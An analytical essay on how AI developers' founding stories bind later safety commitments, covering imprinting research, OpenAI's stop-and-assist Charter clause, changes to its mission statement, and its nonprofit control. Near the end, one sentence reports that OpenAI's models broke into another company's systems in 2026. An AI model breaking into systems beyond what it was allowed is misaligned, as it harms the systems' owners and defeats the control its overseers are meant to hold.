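# How the founding narratives of AI developers shape their later safety commitments

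## What a founding story is and how it can bind a company

In December 2015 OpenAI's founders announced a non-profit laboratory that would not need to generate a financial return. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise billions of dollars from investors.

OpenAI is one of a few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The founders of several others also explained why their company had to exist, often arguing that somebody else would probably build a dangerous technology badly. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, and when they sold it to Google in 2014 they asked for an ethics board. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021 to build large models with safety research at the center. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, started Safe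 Superintelligence with two partners in 2024 and promised to release nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. Some of these founders wrote their reasons into legal documents, share structures and safety policies. It is hard to establish whether those reasons later constrained anybody, because a company has a strong incentive to claim that its decisions match what it always stood for.

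A founding narrative is the account a company gives of why its founders created it, what danger or failure it was meant to address, and why those founders are the right people to act. OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading laboratory that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest, and they intended OpenAI to be that laboratory.

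A mission statement is shorter than a founding narrative and gives only the goal. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, where AGI means autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Anthropic's mission, to see the world safely through the arrival of transformative AI, is nearly the same, but its founding narrative differs a good deal because its founders had just left OpenAI. The OpenAI Charter of 2018 is a published statement of principles, not a charter in the legal sense of a certificate of incorporation, which courts enforce. Its principles include a pledge to stop competing with a safer rival that is close to AGI. A safety policy is an operating document that sets out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies revise these policies fairly often. Anthropic,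 for example, issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. The founding narrative gives the reasons behind such documents and can outlast them.

### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Scholars of science and technology first studied stories of this kind at the national level. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that had to be contained because it might get out of control. In South Korea the dominant idea was "atoms for development", which the state built into its scientific and political practice. The two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the spread of the anti-nuclear movement, and Jasanoff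 and Kim trace the difference to what each had imagined beforehand.

Their first definition, quoted in Carrigan's *The voyages of concepts* (2021), covered only "nation-specific" projects. In the 2015 essay collection *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, Jasanoff widened it to "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can bring about. Under this definition, many people must share the vision, institutions must keep it steady through, say, budgets, laws or job descriptions, and somebody must act it out in public. Carrigan objects that these conditions vary independently, so two visions that both go by the name may have little in common.

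Jasanoff divides the life of an imaginary into four phases: origin, embedding, resistance and extension. It starts among a small elite, sometimes with a single person. In a 2017 review of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* for the British Society for Literature and Science, Matthew Paskins picks out the chapter on Cecil Rhodes, whose personal vision of mining, agriculture and the separation of people through architecture grew into the infrastructure of a racist state. In the embedding phase, people attach the vision to tangible things and existing norms, so that dropping it would mean rebuilding them. In the resistance phase, critics protest or put forward a rival vision. In the extension phase, others carry the vision elsewhere, usually altering it on the way. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 articles that use the concept, describes how the Massachusetts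 Institute of Technology's innovation model changed abroad. Planners in Britain confined it to a cluster at Cambridge University, those in Portugal made it a nationwide network, and those in Singapore made it part of a strategy of global alliances.

At an AI company, the equivalent sequence begins when a few founders agree on a danger. They write that concern into articles of incorporation, hiring criteria and release procedures. Employees, rivals or courts push back, and other companies or governments adopt the language. This sequence isn't guaranteed. Hendriks and colleagues cite a study of technologies in Sweden for removing carbon dioxide from the air, which had strong support from technical experts and some policymakers but not from the wider public.

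The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* uses the word "imaginary" only for visions that "take hold in other minds" and that people start working to make real, so a launch announcement is not yet an imaginary. The FAQ does count technology companies, such as IBM and Apple, among the institutions that have their own imaginaries.

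The concept works differently for a company than for a state. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies it to OpenAI and Anthropic and finds that the main difference is the source of authority. A state can appeal to elections, territory and ultimately force, while the two companies have technical capacity and capital but no formal democratic accountability for the futures they promote. A company is also much easier to leave than a country, because employees can resign and customers can go elsewhere. And a company's board can abandon its founding story with a single vote, which no parliament can do to a national self-image.

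The evidence differs too. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society notes in its guidance on methods that many corporations produce no official records or histories, so researchers have to rely on websites, films and advertising. AI companies are a partial exception, because litigation has made some of their founders' emails public.

Carrigan suspects that scholars call a vision "collective" simply because it has spread, and finds a lot of competition between imaginaries in Jasanoff's work but none within one. That omission matters inside a company, because the founders, investors, safety researchers and sales staff may each have their own version of the founding story, and an essay by the chief executive is evidence of only one version.

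Mager and Katzenbach (2021), in *Future imaginaries in the making and governing of digital technology*, call such visions "multiple, contested, and commodified". The word "commodified" points to the most obvious objection to taking them seriously, which is that they help to sell things. As Barkett presents the objection, talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation, and talk of humanity helps manage the risk of regulation. Barkett replies that this takes the companies' interests as given, when a chief executive who writes about the fate of civilization is also helping to create the role of authorized steward, whose interests the essay then expresses. That may well be right, but Barkett relies on a close reading of two essays from 2024, which can't show what a company would have done without them. A record of a company acting against its commercial interest because of its story would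 be better evidence.

### Imprinting and the Stanford study

Sociologists of organizations study how a company's founding can have lasting effects, a process they call imprinting. Arthur Stinchcombe argued in a 1965 essay that organizations take on features of the period in which they are founded, and often keep them long afterward. According to *Historicizing Imprinting*, those features sometimes survive growth, changes in management, and entry into new markets and industries. *Imprinting Effects of Entrepreneurs in Family Owned Firms* quotes the now standard definition of imprinting, which Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik gave in 2013. Under that definition, an organization develops characteristics that reflect its environment "during a brief period of susceptibility", and these characteristics persist even after the environment has changed a great deal.

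Companies are usually open to lasting influence when they are founded, but Marquis (2019), in *Theorizing Historical Processes*, adds later transitions such as going public or changing the main business. A restructuring or stock offering may therefore leave its own mark. Imprints from the founding can also persist after the founders leave. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips, in *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, studied a social venture whose entrepreneurs left soon after starting it, and they treat its imprints as a kind of sediment that keeps developing.

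Under this definition, the environment leaves the imprint, and the founders' words are only one part of that environment. A laboratory full of former academics might publish its research freely for years because academics normally publish, even without a founding story about openness.

The best numbers on founders' ideas come from *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001), which drew on interviews and surveys at 173 young technology firms in Silicon Valley. Each firm had at least ten employees, and the typical firm was six years old at the first visit, in 1994 or 1995. Interviewers asked a founder whether there had been "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" at the start, and asked the current chief executive the same about the present. Two researchers then coded each answer on three dimensions: what would attach employees to the firm, how managers would select them, and how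 they would control the work. Of the 36 possible combinations, five made up most of the coherent blueprints.

| Founder's model | What attaches staff | Basis of selection | Means of control | Share of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills | Peers and culture | 34% |
| Commitment | "Love", a sense of belonging | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 13% |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 11% |
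| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 7% |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills | Formal procedures | 6% |

The remaining 30 percent or so of founders had blueprints that fitted none of the five.

These blueprints lasted moderately well. In 44.1 percent of the firms, the founder's model and the current chief executive's matched on all three dimensions. Around six in ten companies still run by a founder had kept the model unchanged, compared with fewer than one in four under an outside or later chief executive. Commitment and bureaucracy were the most durable models, and no firm that began with the commitment model ended up with the bureaucracy model.

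Baron and colleagues measured how changing the blueprint affected staff turnover, using yearly figures from the 101 firms that supplied them. Average turnover was about 13 percent a year. Their simplest regression predicts the square root of a firm's turnover rate as 2.594 plus 0.660 for each dimension of the blueprint that changed. Squaring the result gives roughly 6.7 percent a year for a firm that kept its founder's model, 10.6 percent after one change, 15.3 after two and 20.9 after three. The article puts the gap between no change and three at 3.92 points, but that figure comes from squaring the increment alone. The effect stayed strong after controls for size, age, industry and venture funding. A new chief executive also predicted departures, but that effect was no longer significant once the regression included the change of blueprint. Employees seem to have left more because the blueprint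 changed than because the chief executive did.

The people who left were apparently long-serving employees. Firms that had changed more had a smaller share of employees with five or more years of service, about 4.6 percentage points smaller for each dimension changed, and a larger share of recent arrivals. Abandoning the commitment or star model looked especially disruptive. Among 54 firms with complete revenue data, those with higher turnover tended to grow more slowly afterward.

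Founders described their original intentions years later, and may have revised them in hindsight. Baron and colleagues have a decent answer to this. The founder's recalled blueprint predicted how much administration the firm had at the time of the interview, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not. We would expect the opposite if people were fitting their stories to the present. However, the researchers could not date the changes in blueprint, so in some firms high turnover may have come first and prompted the new model. The blueprints were also about employment, and nobody asked these founders about dangers to the public. The study supports a limited claim about AI companies, that a company that abandons what people signed up for is likely to lose some of its longest-serving staff, though more than half the firms studied changed their blueprints anyway.

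### Decoupling

A founding feature can also last for decades without affecting what the organization does. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977, in *Institutionalized Organizations*, that organizations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect to see them. The structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. Following them strictly would often interfere with the work, so managers keep goals vague, avoid close inspection and rely on everybody's good faith. A hospital, for example, can count the patients it treats but not how many it cures. Meyer and Rowan called the resulting gap between formal structure and actual conduct decoupling.

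An AI company could decouple a safety board from its release decisions by appointing members, giving the board a remit and a web page, and then never consulting it. This can happen without anyone lying, because the people who set up the board may believe in it while those who ship the product are working to a deadline.

Decoupling, in which a company's conduct departs from its stated commitments, differs from open revision, in which the company changes the commitments themselves. If a company deletes a promise and then does what the new text allows, its conduct still matches its words. An observer checking for hypocrisy will find none, even though the old promise failed to hold.

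### Four channels from story to decision

A founding story affects a company's later decisions only if somebody acts on it. It can influence those decisions through legal text, hiring, the premises people use in internal reasoning, and reputation.

Of the ways a founding story can bind a company, legal text depends least on goodwill. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI over its restructuring because its founders had set it up as a charity, and state officials oversee charities. How strongly legal text binds a company depends on its wording and on who can enforce it. OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough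 stake can sue to enforce that balance, so members of the public cannot, even if the stated purpose is to benefit humanity.

The Stanford findings bear most directly on recruitment. A founding story about danger attracts people who take the danger seriously and may leave if the company disappoints them. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that safety had lost out to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. A departure like this hurts the company, but it also removes someone who would have objected next time. The constraint that staff place on a company can therefore weaken each time it ignores them and some leave.

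A founding story can also shape a company's internal reasoning, though this is harder to observe, and it can justify a risk as easily as forbid one. OpenAI's leaders have long held that society adapts better to a series of increasingly strong models than to one sudden leap. For anyone who accepts that premise, releasing a model is a safety measure, and holding one back needs a justification. The OpenAI Charter includes the pledge to stand aside for a safer rival, but also the statement that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence on how AGI turns out. That statement makes safety a reason to build quickly and to be at the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at a given time and the companies that build them.

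Premises of this sort also keep people from considering some options. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity; one from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to accelerate; and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harms to marginalized people today. The first leads to global controls and an "off switch", the second leads to hostility toward almost any regulation, and the third allows for refusing a harmful system even when engineers could build it. The comparison cannot show that any government acted on these texts, but it does show that agreeing on what the danger is settles much of the policy argument.

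The last channel is reputation. In May 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter against military contracts, arguing, according to *Time*, that such work damaged the company's standing as a leader in ethical AI. An appeal like this works only if executives expect to lose something by ignoring it, such as customers, recruits or the patience of regulators. But a reputation for safety can also weaken the constraint, because a company that people trust can sometimes take a risk that would cause an outcry at a rival.

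### Three tests

In each of these channels, a company can look constrained when it isn't. Executives who delay a model for commercial reasons may publicly say they did so on principle, and after a few years they may remember it that way themselves. Three tests help to distinguish constraint from later justification: cost, order and comparison.

One test of whether a founding story binds a company is whether the company gave something up to follow it. A story that recommends only what was profitable anyway may be no more than advertising, a possibility Barkett could not rule out from essays alone. A forgone contract, a postponed launch, or a surrender of control over the board is better evidence than any statement of values, though it is not conclusive, since a company may accept a loss one year to build a reputation it can profit from the next.

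The test of order is whether a company stated a principle before making the decision it is meant to explain. Baron and colleagues had to worry about founders reconstructing their intentions from memory, and the same worry applies to every interview in which a chief executive explains what the company was always about. Dated documents address this problem by showing when a principle was stated. If it first appears in the blog post announcing the decision, it can't be used to explain that decision. The version of a document also matters, because a company that edits its policy in March and complies with it in April has followed the edited policy, not necessarily the original.

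A decision can pass the first two tests and still have nothing to do with the story, so the third test compares companies that told different stories and faced the same pressure. The American and South Korean responses to Chernobyl are informative because both countries were responding to the same accident. Suppose a company delays a model for six months at considerable expense, citing a policy it published a year before. If a rival with no such policy also delayed for six months after the same security scare, the scare is the more likely cause. This comparison is weaker for AI companies because there are few of them and they compete for the same chips, customers and researchers. The founders of Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence also include people who had earlier founded or worked at OpenAI, so their companies' stories are partly responses to OpenAI's.

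## OpenAI's pledge to stop competing and assist a safer rival

OpenAI's founding story was partly a response to Google, DeepMind's owner. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If somebody was going to do it anyway, Altman wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of founders' emails released through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and on OpenAI's blog.

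The public announcement that December did not mention Google. OpenAI (2015) said that it was free from the need for a financial return, that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and that it would share any patents with the world. Its funders had committed $1 billion. Musk had pushed for that figure, telling Altman that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent.

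The founders kept thinking about their rivalry with DeepMind. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Altman said that Musk had left in 2018 after losing faith in OpenAI's chances. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the court saw an email in which Musk wrote that OpenAI would never be a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind.

OpenAI's promise of openness was weaker than it sounded. In a 2016 email, Ilya Sutskever, then the company's research director, wrote that it would make sense to "start being less open" as the laboratory got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". VentureBeat also quotes Sutskever as writing that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, for recruitment.

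Within about a year of the announcement, at least two founders privately regarded open publication as temporary. OpenAI told the public in its 2018 Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. It followed that principle the next year when it held back the language model GPT-2, although most people would have expected open publication from its name.

### The terms of the clause

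OpenAI's founders wanted to reach AGI before Google did, but they also worried about starting a race. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified in Musk's lawsuit to "a lot of discussions" about how to avoid starting one, according to California Insider. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI wrote that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It made an unusual pledge to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. This stop-and-assist clause fits with another line in the Charter, which says OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI.

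Nearly every term in the clause is open to argument, and the Charter does not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". A rival might qualify because it had a strict safety policy, a non-profit parent, or simply the trust of OpenAI's directors. Even Anthropic, which looks like the obvious candidate because of its emphasis on safety research, might not qualify. Its founders left OpenAI because they disagreed about how to run an AI company, so an OpenAI board could fairly plausibly deny that the two share values.

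It is also hard to tell when a project is "close to building AGI". Anyone applying the Charter's definition of AGI has to decide whether "most economically valuable work" includes physical work, whether to measure that work in jobs or wages, and how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may need. Two honest forecasters could decide differently and predict dates for AGI that are years apart.

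The words "before we do" could mean that OpenAI must stop competing and assist a rival whenever the rival will probably reach AGI first, or only when the rival is close to AGI and OpenAI is not. If both were close and the rival was probably ahead, only the first reading would require OpenAI to stop.

OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger "might be" a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but this is an example rather than a rule. OpenAI didn't specify in the clause whose estimate counts or who decides whether a rival meets the conditions. The non-profit's board was presumably the natural body to decide in 2018, but its members would have depended on OpenAI's staff for forecasts of OpenAI's progress.

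The clause does not specify what stopping or assisting would involve. OpenAI might have to stop training new models or only stop selling them, and assistance could mean anything from giving advice to handing over researchers and chips. OpenAI left these details to "case-by-case agreements", so the rival would have to agree to them as well.

For several years the Charter had some contractual force. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and several non-profit advocates, quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier for-profit arm. The agreement put the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Investors who signed it would have had weak grounds to complain if the board had decided to help a competitor.

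### A worked example

Suppose everyone accepts a rival as value-aligned and safety-conscious, and OpenAI uses the suggested trigger. OpenAI would estimate each company's chance of building AGI within two years.

| OpenAI's estimate for itself | OpenAI's estimate for the rival | Would the clause bind OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | No. The rival is well ahead but still below one half. |
| 30% | 55% | Yes. |
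| 55% | 70% | Only if "before we do" means that the rival will probably finish first. |
| 60% | 55% | No. OpenAI expects to finish first. |

Suppose OpenAI gives itself a 60 percent chance of success and the rival 55, while the rival gives itself 60 percent and OpenAI 45. Both companies agree that the rival has a better-than-even chance, but OpenAI should stand aside according to the rival's figures and carry on according to its own. If the rival had made the same pledge, neither company would stop, because each believes it is ahead. The clause has no procedure for settling such disagreements, which are likely because each company knows about its own unreleased models and has to guess at the other's.

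The clause can leave OpenAI with no obligation to stop even when, by its own figures, the race is nearly even and will probably end within two years. If each company's chance of success is constant over time and independent of the other's, OpenAI's 60 percent chance over two years corresponds to a rate of −ln(0.40)/2, or about 0.46 a year, and the rival's 55 percent chance to −ln(0.45)/2, or about 0.40. The probability that the rival finishes first is its share of the combined rate, 0.40/(0.46 + 0.40), which is about 47 percent. The probability that at least one company succeeds within two years is 1 − (0.40 × 0.45), or 82 percent.

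The clause binds OpenAI most clearly when the company admits that it is well behind. OpenAI would then give up less by standing aside, because it would probably have lost anyway. The clause is least likely to bind in a close race between two leaders, which is the situation OpenAI cited as its reason for writing it.

### The talks with Anthropic in November 2023

The pledge came closest to being tested in the days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, when the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever, then a director, described the talks in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. By his account, Anthropic would have merged with OpenAI and taken over its leadership. He did not know whether Helen Toner, another director, had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her.

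The board held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever recalled that they expressed excitement about the idea but raised practical difficulties. The Information's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks* notes that the deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. The discussions ended quickly because of obstacles that Sutskever could not identify.

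The directors disagree about how serious the merger proposal was. Sutskever was "very unhappy" with it and remembered the others as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner has publicly denied arranging the call and denied that the other directors supported a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*. Toner later testified that a merger was one of several difficult options at a time when OpenAI's whole executive team was threatening to resign, according to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a brief summary of a press report.

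Nobody appears to have invoked the clause. Sutskever did not mention the Charter when describing the talks, and Toner's reported reasons concerned a company that was collapsing. Neither account includes a claim that Anthropic was about to build AGI, which was a condition of the clause. The Charter may have made it easier for directors to consider joining a competitor, but there is no direct evidence for this, and a board losing its executives has many other reasons to look for a partner.

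The episode suggests a practical problem with the pledge. If OpenAI's board decided to assist a rival, the company's executives and researchers would have to do the work. In 2023 the executives threatened to leave over a change of chief executive, and an order to stop competing would require much more of them.

### Two commitments about rivals in 2025

In October 2025 the clause came under some outside supervision, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the new public benefit corporation (PBC) to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware News (2025) reports that Delaware's condition was that the corporation would use those principles in carrying out the mission. Not For Private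 Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in the Delaware office calling the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

The campaigners concluded that OpenAI had recommitted itself to the stop-and-assist pledge. They also warned that the pledge would not legally bind the corporation unless OpenAI wrote it into the certificate of incorporation, which it had not done. The California memorandum requires OpenAI to give the state 21 days' notice before it changes the corporation's mission, transfers control or moves its headquarters out of California, but not before it changes the Charter. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the state's written consent, but it is less clear whether it could publish a shorter Charter at the same web address.

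Six months earlier, OpenAI had made a different commitment about competitors. Its Preparedness Framework is the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in an area of risk if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

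The two commitments do not contradict each other, because the Charter concerns a careful rival while the framework concerns a careless one. The framework's reasoning is also defensible. If a dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere, OpenAI's strictest safeguards may inconvenience its customers without protecting many people. Still, the framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards because of a competitor, whereas the Charter would make it slow down.

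The framework's permission to relax safeguards is much easier to use than the Charter clause. The permission has stated conditions, and staff consult the framework before releases. An internal group judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has published nothing comparable for the Charter clause. If a founding story influences a company through the rules its employees apply, the framework is likely to matter more often than the Charter.

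### The mission statement and the word "safely"

The OpenAI non-profit describes its mission in its annual tax return. Tax authorities can use the wording to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the returns for 2016 to 2024.

In 2016 OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans and capabilities openly. It dropped the line about sharing in 2018. Its tax return for 2021 replaced the promise to help the world with a goal of developing and responsibly deploying safe AI itself. That change drew less attention than later ones, but it bears more directly on the pledge to stop competing and assist a rival. An organization that exists to build the technology has more to lose by standing aside than one that exists to help the world build it, which can succeed through somebody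 else's work.

In 2022 OpenAI added "safely" to its mission statement, making its mission to build AI "that safely benefits humanity". In its tax return for 2024, released in November 2025, OpenAI shortened the statement to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It dropped "safely" and the phrase about having no need to generate a financial return, which had been there from the start.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of non-profit accountability at Tufts University who first noticed the deletion, reads it as a sign that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of safety. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), he argues that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it. OpenAI said it had rephrased its mission and still planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI and share the benefits. It said the words and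 the approach had changed "to serve the same goal".

OpenAI has a reasonable point about the word "safely". Gioino writes that it appeared in every earlier return, but the article's own list shows it only in 2022 and 2023, although "safe" was in all of them. The shorter 2024 statement also closely follows the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter, a sentence that never contained "safely". The deletion alone is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's attitude changed in 2024. Ebrahim's concern about accountability still holds, because the shorter statement lacks the reference to safety that regulators could have held against the company.

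OpenAI's founding announcement has also lost the word "safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the text on the day of its release, including the hope that AI would be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording the next day. On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends "as possible". It is unclear when or why somebody changed it, and they may have been tidying an awkward phrase. But the page is still dated December 11, 2015, so a reader would take it for the original.

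### Altman's principles of April 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, 2026, set out five principles to guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It did not include the stop-and-assist clause. However, the Charter, which contains the clause, stayed on OpenAI's website, and the agreements with the two states remained in force. The documents therefore do not fully support Euronews's (2026) report that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

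Part of the old idea survives in the new text. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the clause in one respect, because it could apply when OpenAI is in the lead and does not depend on finding a rival with the right values. It would also fit the close race in the worked example, where the clause does not bind OpenAI.

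But Altman's passage is a forecast, while the clause was a commitment. He gives no threshold, and nothing in the passage would require OpenAI to give up its place to anyone. Two companies could collaborate on a safety problem for a month and then resume competing.

The account of the danger has also changed. In 2018 OpenAI feared a hurried race, and helping another project was a sensible response. In 2026 Altman's main fear was that a few companies would control superintelligence. Euronews reports that Altman had written on a personal blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution was for "no one to have the ring". On this view, helping a rival finish first might make matters worse, since it would combine the talent and computing power of two leading laboratories in one project. This is probably the best argument for dropping the clause,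 though the post does not make it or mention the clause.

Critics found a more commercial logic in the principles. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that Altman's alternative to concentrated power is wide access to AI rather than more competing providers, so OpenAI can remain a central supplier while describing itself as a force for decentralization. Altman also uses the principle of universal prosperity to justify buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) sees a shift from the long-term risks of AGI to present-day economic and political questions. Willison noted that another commitment tied to AGI apparently ended the day after the post appeared. That clause would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

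Altman defends change in general by saying that OpenAI must be ready to update its positions as it learns. The post includes a promise to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". OpenAI made a poor start on this by leaving out the Charter's best-known promise without comment. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to confirm that it remained committed to stop and assist, and to describe any preparations for carrying out the clause.

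### Cost, order and comparison

OpenAI has not publicly given anything up because of the clause. This alone does not prove that the pledge is empty, since a rival may never have met the conditions. OpenAI's lack of preparation is stronger evidence. It has not named a body to decide when the clause applies, defined "value-aligned" or asked outsiders to estimate each laboratory's progress, though all of this would have been much easier than standing aside. The promise has also become harder to keep. In 2018 OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory without a major product. By 2026 it had shareholders, vast commitments to buy computing power and, reportedly, plans to offer stock to the public, so if it stopped competing, other people would lose a great deal of money.

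OpenAI published the pledge in April 2018, three years before Anthropic was founded, so nobody can have written it to justify a later decision about that company. However, OpenAI left the specifics to be decided when a case arose. Whoever applied the pledge would then have to write most of the rule with a particular competitor in mind and a great deal at stake.

The best evidence for comparing OpenAI with other companies comes from September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman backed the call and said OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic had made on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI,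 Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Anthropic and Google had no stop-and-assist clause of their own, and none of the three companies stopped competing with the others. Shared alarm explains their joint work better than the Charter does, and that work looks more like the collaboration in Altman's 2026 text.

Even this limited cooperation brought legal trouble. Amodei had written that coordinating on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which four consumers quoted such statements and accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of illegally agreeing to slow AI. A stop-and-assist agreement would go further than coordination on pace, because one company would promise a rival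 that it would stop competing altogether.

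## OpenAI's nonprofit control and the attempts to enforce it

The stop-and-assist pledge depended on directors who would put OpenAI's mission ahead of its business. The founders had provided for such directors in December 2015, when they incorporated OpenAI in Delaware as a nonprofit with no shareholders. In the certificate of incorporation, they wrote that the laboratory's purpose was to fund AI research that would benefit the public, and that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person". They also said they would seek to release their technology as open source "when applicable".

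Incorporating as a nonprofit gave part of OpenAI's founding story legal force. A charity's directors owe their duty to its stated purpose, and they cannot share out its surplus among themselves. The directors of an ordinary company answer to shareholders, who can replace them if they put humanity's interests ahead of profit.

By 2017, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) recounts, the founders were convinced that the nonprofit needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted to control it, the others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary, which limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore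 collect at most $1 billion. On a twentyfold return, that investor would have kept the whole $200 million, as in an ordinary company, so the cap mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on an extraordinary scale.

The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors had no vote on who sat on that board. OpenAI promised that only a minority of the directors would hold stakes in the subsidiary, and that those who did would not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. It also reserved the governance of AGI for the nonprofit and excluded AGI from Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology.

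### Who could enforce the duty

Only the directors could act on their duty to the mission from inside OpenAI, and the power to enforce that duty from outside belonged mainly to two elected officials, the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere.

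Humanity could not sue, and neither could OpenAI's employees or customers. Donors generally cannot sue over how a charity spends an ordinary gift, but they may have a claim if the gift created a charitable trust, meaning that the charity accepted the money for a specific purpose and must honor that purpose. In March 2025, a federal judge refused Musk's request to block OpenAI's restructuring and indicated that his whole case would depend on whether his donations had created such a trust, according to Fortune (2025).

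Outsiders had to petition the attorneys general. In the *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, outside groups asked California to halt the restructuring and transfer the charity's assets to an independent nonprofit. Musk asked the state to join his lawsuit, but it declined. According to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, officials wrote that he had not shown how the suit would benefit the public and that he appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. A group led by Musk had offered $97.4 billion for those assets two months earlier.

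### Five days in November 2023

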